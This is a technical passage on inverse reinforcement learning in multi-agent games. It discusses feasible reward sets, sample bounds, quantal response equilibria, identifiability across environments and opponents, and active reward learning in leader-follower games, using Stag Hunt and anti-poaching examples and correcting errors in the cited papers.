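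The loss can be much larger in a longer game. Freihaut and Ramponi construct one in which the first joint action sends the agents to one of three states, where they stay forever. Agents trained on a feasible but wrong reward may choose badly at the start and lose reward at every later step. The most an agent could then gain by changing its policy is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 100 times the loss at a single step if $\gamma = 0.99$.

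An earlier version of the paper, from February 2025, also gives an explicit formula for the rewards that fit an equilibrium without random choices. This formula is too narrow because it requires hunter 1 to get the same reward in HH as in SS, which excludes the original game. The inequalities above are the correct condition.

One remedy is to require the rewards to explain every equilibrium of the original game. Seeing HH as well as SS would rule out both alternatives in the table. But agents may only ever play one equilibrium, and Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one is intractable in general. The remedy doesn't help in the two-agent game, because DD is the only equilibrium.

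### How many observations does it take?

Even the feasible set can be impossible to estimate. In an exact equilibrium, an agent randomises only between actions that are equally good for it, so if agent 1 cooperates even once in 10,000 rounds on average, its loss from cooperating must be exactly zero, whereas if it never cooperates, the loss could be zero or any positive number. An agent that cooperates this rarely would show no cooperation in 1,000 rounds about 90% of the time, and the analyst could not then tell which of two very different feasible sets is correct.

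Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, prove that no fixed number of observations is enough for all such cases. They then assume that each player uses every action in its strategy with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. To estimate the feasible set within an error of $\epsilon$, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, an algorithm needs in the worst case at least on the order of

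$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

observations, where $n$ is here the number of actions per player. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions the players use at all. For $\pi_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 300. The second is the cost of estimating how often they use them.

Barbara and colleagues also let each player fall short of its best response by up to $\alpha$. This makes the feasible set learnable without a minimum probability, but the number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. They recommend estimating the whole set first and choosing a reward from it later, when the analyst may know more about the game, for example that it is symmetric. More observations make the estimate of the set more accurate but don't shrink the set.

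### What noisy play reveals

Noise in the agents' actions helps, as noise in a judge's labels does, because an agent that never makes mistakes reveals only which action is best. In an entropy-regularised game, each agent maximises its expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy (randomness) of its policy, so a larger $\lambda$ makes play noisier.

Take a single round in which agent 1 chooses action $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$ and agent 2 chooses $b$ with probability $\nu(b)$. Agent 1's average reward for $a$ is

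$$\bar r_1(a) = \sum_b \nu(b)\, r_1(a,b),$$

and it chooses $\mu$ to maximise

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\bar r_1(a) - \lambda \sum_a \mu(a)\log\mu(a).$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $\mu(a)$ equals the same constant $\kappa$:

$$\bar r_1(a) - \lambda\log\mu(a) - \lambda = \kappa.$$

Subtracting this equation for one action from the equation for another gives

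$$\bar r_1(a) - \bar r_1(a') = \lambda\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(a')}.$$

When every agent responds to the others in this way, the policies form a quantal response equilibrium. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) used a related idea, the logistic best response equilibrium, to extend an established single-agent method to several agents. Their method recovers one reward function instead of the whole feasible set.

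With two actions, the last equation is the Bradley-Terry model. The agent acts as a judge comparing its own two actions, but the value of each action is an average over what the other agent might do.

In a longer game, an action's value also includes what comes after it. If $V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$, including the entropy bonus, subtracting the future part leaves

$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,r_1(s,a,b) = \lambda\log\mu(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s').$$

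Freihaut and Ramponi use this equation. Its left-hand side is again an average over agent 2's actions. If agent 1 has $|A|$ actions and agent 2 has $|B|$, each state has $|A||B|$ unknown rewards for agent 1 but only $|A|$ such equations.

In one round of the two-agent game, cooperating lowers agent 1's reward by 1 whatever agent 2 does, so the average difference is also −1. With $\lambda = 1$, agent 1 cooperates with probability $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.269$. The table compares this probability with the labels from agent 1's judge.

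| Data about agent 1 | Probability | Log-odds | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching: agent 1 cooperates | 0.269 | −1 | Cooperating costs it 1 |
| Label: DD over CD | 0.731 | 1 | Cooperating costs it 1 |
| Label: CC over CD | 0.953 | 3 | Agent 2's cooperation gives it 3 |

Watching the agents for 100 rounds estimates the cost of cooperating as precisely as 100 comparison labels do, with a standard error of about 0.23. But it doesn't reveal how much agent 1 values agent 2's cooperation, because agent 1 would still cooperate 26.9% of the time if that cooperation were worth 0 or 100 to it. More generally, adding any function of the other agents' actions to an agent's reward in a one-round game leaves its choices unchanged. The simplest reward that fits agent 1's behaviour is $-c_1$, the same misleading reward that an analyst could infer from a judge who follows regret.

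A longer game can reveal the missing 3 if agent 1 can influence what agent 2 does later. For example, agent 2 might be a program that cooperates in the second round only if agent 1 cooperated in the first. Cooperating in the first round then lowers agent 1's immediate reward by 1 but raises its next-round reward by 3, so agent 1 cooperates there with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.881$. In the second round, it cooperates 26.9% of the time, as before. If the analyst knows that the payoffs are the same in both rounds, they can infer the loss of 1 from the second round and then the gain of 3 from the first. Without that knowledge, they can't rule out that agent 1 simply enjoys cooperating in the first round.

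### How far noise solves the problem

In simulations of simple games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards inferred from noisy equilibria created no new equilibria in which no agent chooses at random. These rewards also correlated better with the true ones than did rewards inferred from Nash equilibria. They attribute this partly to the noise, which makes the agents try every action, and partly to the uniqueness of the equilibrium.

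Some games, however, have more than one quantal response equilibrium. The original Stag Hunt with $\lambda = 0.25$ for both hunters has three in which the hunters behave alike. Each hunter chooses stag with probability about 0.03 in one, 0.13 in another and almost 1 in the third. The equations for inferring rewards hold in all three, but even an analyst who knew the rewards exactly could not predict from them alone which equilibrium the hunters would play.

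Rare actions also remain a problem. Freihaut and Ramponi give a sufficient number of samples for estimating the feasible set, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S||A||B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4},$$

where $R_{\max}$ limits the size of the rewards and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which either agent takes any action. Halving $\Delta_{\min}$ multiplies the bound by 16. The result also assumes that the analyst can sample what happens after any joint action in any state. With comparisons, an analyst who has a recording of a rare action can ask about it as often as necessary.

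### A worked example and its noise scale

The February 2025 version contains a numerical example that shows what noisy play can and cannot determine. Write $A$ for a hunter's reward when both choose stag and $D$ for its reward when both choose hare. Let $B$ be the reward of a hunter who alone chooses hare, and $C$ that of a hunter who alone chooses stag. The true values are $A = 3$, $D = 1$ and $B = C = 0$. Freihaut and Ramponi set $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, and report that hunter 1 chooses stag with probability 0.78 and hunter 2 with probability 0.89. Each hunter's choices give one equation for its average advantage from stag over hare. With the signs arranged so that the right-hand sides are positive, the two equations are

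$$0.89(A-B) - 0.11(D-C) = 2.58 \quad \text{for hunter 1,}$$
$$0.78(A-B) - 0.22(D-C) = 2.14 \quad \text{for hunter 2.}$$

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives $A - B = 3.02$, and then $D - C = 0.98$. These are close to the true values of 3 and 1. The paper gives $B - A = 3$, which has the wrong sign.

The example also uses $\lambda$ differently from the paper's definition, in which $\lambda$ multiplies the entropy. Under that definition, $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ would make the right-hand side of the first equation $0.5\log(0.78/0.22) \approx 0.63$. The paper's 2.58 comes from dividing by 0.5 instead, apart from rounding. In the example, then, $\lambda$ is an inverse temperature, so larger values mean less noise. With the stated definition, the hunters would choose stag with probabilities of about 0.996 and 0.95.

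The difference matters because an analyst has to know the noise scale to turn behaviour into rewards. Someone who combined the printed probabilities with the stated definition would get $A - B \approx -0.8$ and $D - C \approx -12$, both with the wrong sign. An error in the noise scale that was the same for the hunters would only rescale the rewards, but here the error differs between them, and the calculation combines their behaviour.

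Two equations are enough to find the two differences only because the game is symmetric, so both hunters have the same payoffs, and because the hunters have different noise levels. If their noise levels were equal and they behaved alike, both hunters would give the same equation. Even the correct differences don't determine whether the hunters are better off in SS or HH. The values $A = 3$, $B = 0$, $C = 9$ and $D = 10$ give the same differences and therefore the same behaviour, but they make both hunters better off in HH.

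### Several environments

For a single agent, the remaining ambiguity is much smaller. Freihaut and Ramponi build on Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), who studied one entropy-regularised agent. For any function $V$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

explains the agent's policy $\pi$. The freedom to choose $V$ is potential shaping, which also remains with comparisons of complete trajectories. So a noisy agent acting alone reveals nearly as much about its reward as a judge does.

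Watching the agent in a second environment can remove this freedom if its reward stays the same but the transitions or the discount factor change. Both environments must then give the same $r(s,a)$:

$$\lambda\log\pi_1 + V_1 - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s')] = \lambda\log\pi_2 + V_2 - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s')].$$

The system has one such equation for each state and action, and $2|S|$ unknown values. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the system's matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. The rank can't be higher, because adding a constant to every reward only shifts $V_1$ and $V_2$ by constants.

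### Several opponents

If the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem with averaged rewards and transitions. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to reduce a problem with $N$ agents to $N$ single-agent problems. The reduction makes the computation manageable, but each of those problems concerns an average reward.

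Freihaut and Ramponi point out that a second opponent can serve as a second environment, since it changes the transitions that agent 1 faces. They prove that agent 1's average reward is then identifiable up to a constant, under the same rank condition. But the theorem requires the average reward to be the same against both opponents. If agent 2 has only two actions and agent 1's reward depends on which one it takes in every state, the averages can be equal only if both opponents have the same policy.

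Varying the opponent can also be informative when it changes agent 1's average gain from cooperating. Suppose cooperating raises agent 1's reward by 1 when agent 2 cooperates and lowers it by 1 when agent 2 defects. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, the average gain is 0 and agent 1 cooperates half the time. Against one that cooperates 90% of the time, the average gain is 0.8 and agent 1 cooperates 69% of the time. These two observations determine both the gain and the loss, but they still don't show how much agent 1 benefits from agent 2's cooperation itself. In the original two-agent game, agent 1 cooperates 26.9% of the time against every opponent, so the analyst learns nothing from varying the opponent.

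To recover more than an average, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that agent 1's reward is separable:

$$r_1(s,a,b) = R_A(s,a) + R_B(s,b).$$

They argue that two environments with the same opponent identify such a reward up to a constant, because the average of $R_B$ cancels when we equate the two environments. But a term that cancels can't be learned from the equations, which determine only the sum of $R_A$ and the average of $R_B$ against that opponent. The two-agent game has separable rewards, and for agent 1 this sum is $-c_1$ plus an unknown constant.

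The February 2025 version adds the assumption that the game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a one-round game, this makes the whole reward identifiable up to a constant. Agent 2's action changes the two agents' rewards by equal and opposite amounts, so agent 2's choices reveal how its action affects agent 1. Suppose agent 1's reward is still $3c_2 - c_1$ and agent 2's is $c_1 - 3c_2$. Agent 2 then loses 3 by cooperating and does so with probability $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.047$. The analyst learns the coefficient 3 from how often agent 2 cooperates and the coefficient 1 from how often agent 1 does.

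Each agent's policy determines how far the reward of each of its actions lies above or below the average under that policy. The matrix that subtracts this average has rank $|A|-1$, and its null space contains only constant vectors.

Both assumptions are necessary for this argument. A general zero-sum game where each player has two actions gives only two equations for three unknown payoff differences. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replace separability with the assumption that the payoffs of an entropy-regularised zero-sum game are a weighted sum of known features, and they give a rank condition under which the players' policies determine the weights.

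### Choosing what to watch

An analyst who takes part in the game can also choose the situations in which the other agent acts. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, from October 2026, studies this in a game where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with noisy but sensible choices. The leader knows its own reward and tries to learn enough about the follower's to choose a good policy.

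This is the paper's idea of strategic identifiability, which measures the error in an inferred reward by its Stackelberg sub-optimality. If the leader uses the policy that would be best for it if the inferred reward were correct, the sub-optimality is how much less it earns than with its truly best policy, given the follower's real responses. Errors in the reward that don't change the leader's decision don't increase the sub-optimality.

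The paper proves that watching the follower respond to one fixed policy may not be enough, even with unlimited data. In a small example, the leader plays L or R, and earns 1 if the follower chooses $b_1$ and 0 if $b_2$. Let $x$ be the follower's gain from choosing $b_1$ over $b_2$ when the leader plays L, and $y$ the gain when the leader plays R. The follower knows the leader's policy but not its actual move. If the leader always plays L and R with equal probability, the follower's choices reveal only $(x+y)/2$.

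| Follower's gains | Choice of $b_1$ against the equal mix | Choice of $b_1$ against L | Choice of $b_1$ against R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 2$, $y = -2$ | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| $x = -2$, $y = 2$ | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The leader should play L in the first case and R in the second, but the follower responds to the equal mix the same way in both. A wrong guess lowers the leader's reward by 0.762 per round. Always playing L instead would reveal $x$ but not $y$, so the leader has to try at least two policies.

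The paper's algorithm chooses these policies deliberately. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. After a warm-up phase, it repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the weights that make the follower's past choices most likely.
2. It finds the leader policy whose next response should give the most information about the weights, counting information about poorly known weights more heavily.
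3. It plays that policy, records the follower's choice and updates the estimate.

In the example, the algorithm would avoid playing only the equal mix, because further responses to it would say nothing about $x - y$.

After $K$ such responses, the leader's loss is very probably at most proportional to $d/\sqrt{K}$, leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the rewards. Four times as many responses therefore halve the bound. The paper also constructs games in which no method can have an average loss below

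$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward of the leader. The algorithm's rate of $K^{-1/2}$ is thus the best possible. The paper further claims an average loss proportional to $\sqrt{d/K}$, which would match the lower bound in $d$ as well, but this doesn't follow from the theorem as stated. With 100 features, the two expressions differ by a factor of 10.

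The guarantee also requires a long warm-up if the follower is nearly rational, because such a follower hardly ever chooses the worse action and its choices contain little information about how much worse that action is. The length of the warm-up grows with $e^{2\eta S}$, where $\eta$ is the inverse of the noise scale and $S$ is an upper bound on the size of the weights. This factor is about 22,000 when $\eta S = 5$. In practice, the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none.

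The main test is a simulated anti-poaching game in which a ranger patrol is the leader and a poacher is the follower. Over 50 runs, the algorithm did about as well as or better than every alternative, including choosing patrol policies at random and using only a single policy. Some alternatives had the advantage of observing play at a known equilibrium, which a real patrol would first have to find. The test shows that choosing policies carefully saves data, but it provides no evidence that real poachers follow the assumed model of noisy choice, because the simulated poachers were programmed to follow it.

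Even a leader that can try every policy learns only the part of the follower's reward that affects the follower's choices. If agent 1 leads in the two-agent game, agent 2 cooperates 26.9% of the time whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 can't discover that its own cooperation is worth 3 to agent 2. Agent 1 can maximise its own reward without this information, but anyone trying to work out whether the two would be better off cooperating needs it.

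### Watching and comparing together

Observed behaviour can help recover individual rewards where team labels cannot, because an agent's choices depend on how the team reward is split. The three sets of payoffs that no team label could distinguish therefore lead to different behaviour when the agents act for themselves with a noise scale of 1.

| Payoffs | Team label: CC over DC | Observed cooperation by each agent |
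|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| Equal split | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Payment of 2 to each cooperator | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The analyst learns from the team labels that agent 1's cooperation raises the team reward by 2, and from watching the agents that it lowers agent 1's own reward by 1. Agent 2 must therefore gain 3. The same calculation for agent 2's cooperation completes both payoff tables, up to a constant for each agent, without any per-agent labels.

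The calculation as given requires separable rewards, but with two agents this assumption is unnecessary if the analyst sees each agent against enough different opponents. Each agent's behaviour then determines its own reward, $r_1$ or $r_2$, up to a function of the other agent's action. The team labels determine the sum of these two functions. Since the functions depend on different actions, their sum determines each of them up to a constant.

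This requires a common unit for the judge and the agents. For example, if the agents are twice as noisy as the analyst believes, they cooperate 37.8% of the time, and the analyst infers a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 2.5. The agents must also pursue their own rewards while the analyst watches, because agents trained on the team reward would reveal only their effect on the team, which the comparisons already reveal.

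With three agents, if agent 3's cooperation gives one of the others a reward of 3, its behaviour and the team labels still don't show whether agent 1 or agent 2 receives it. Letting the agents play in pairs would settle this, provided that their rewards stay the same in each pair. Per-agent labels for agent 1 that compare recordings with and without agent 3's cooperation would also settle it.
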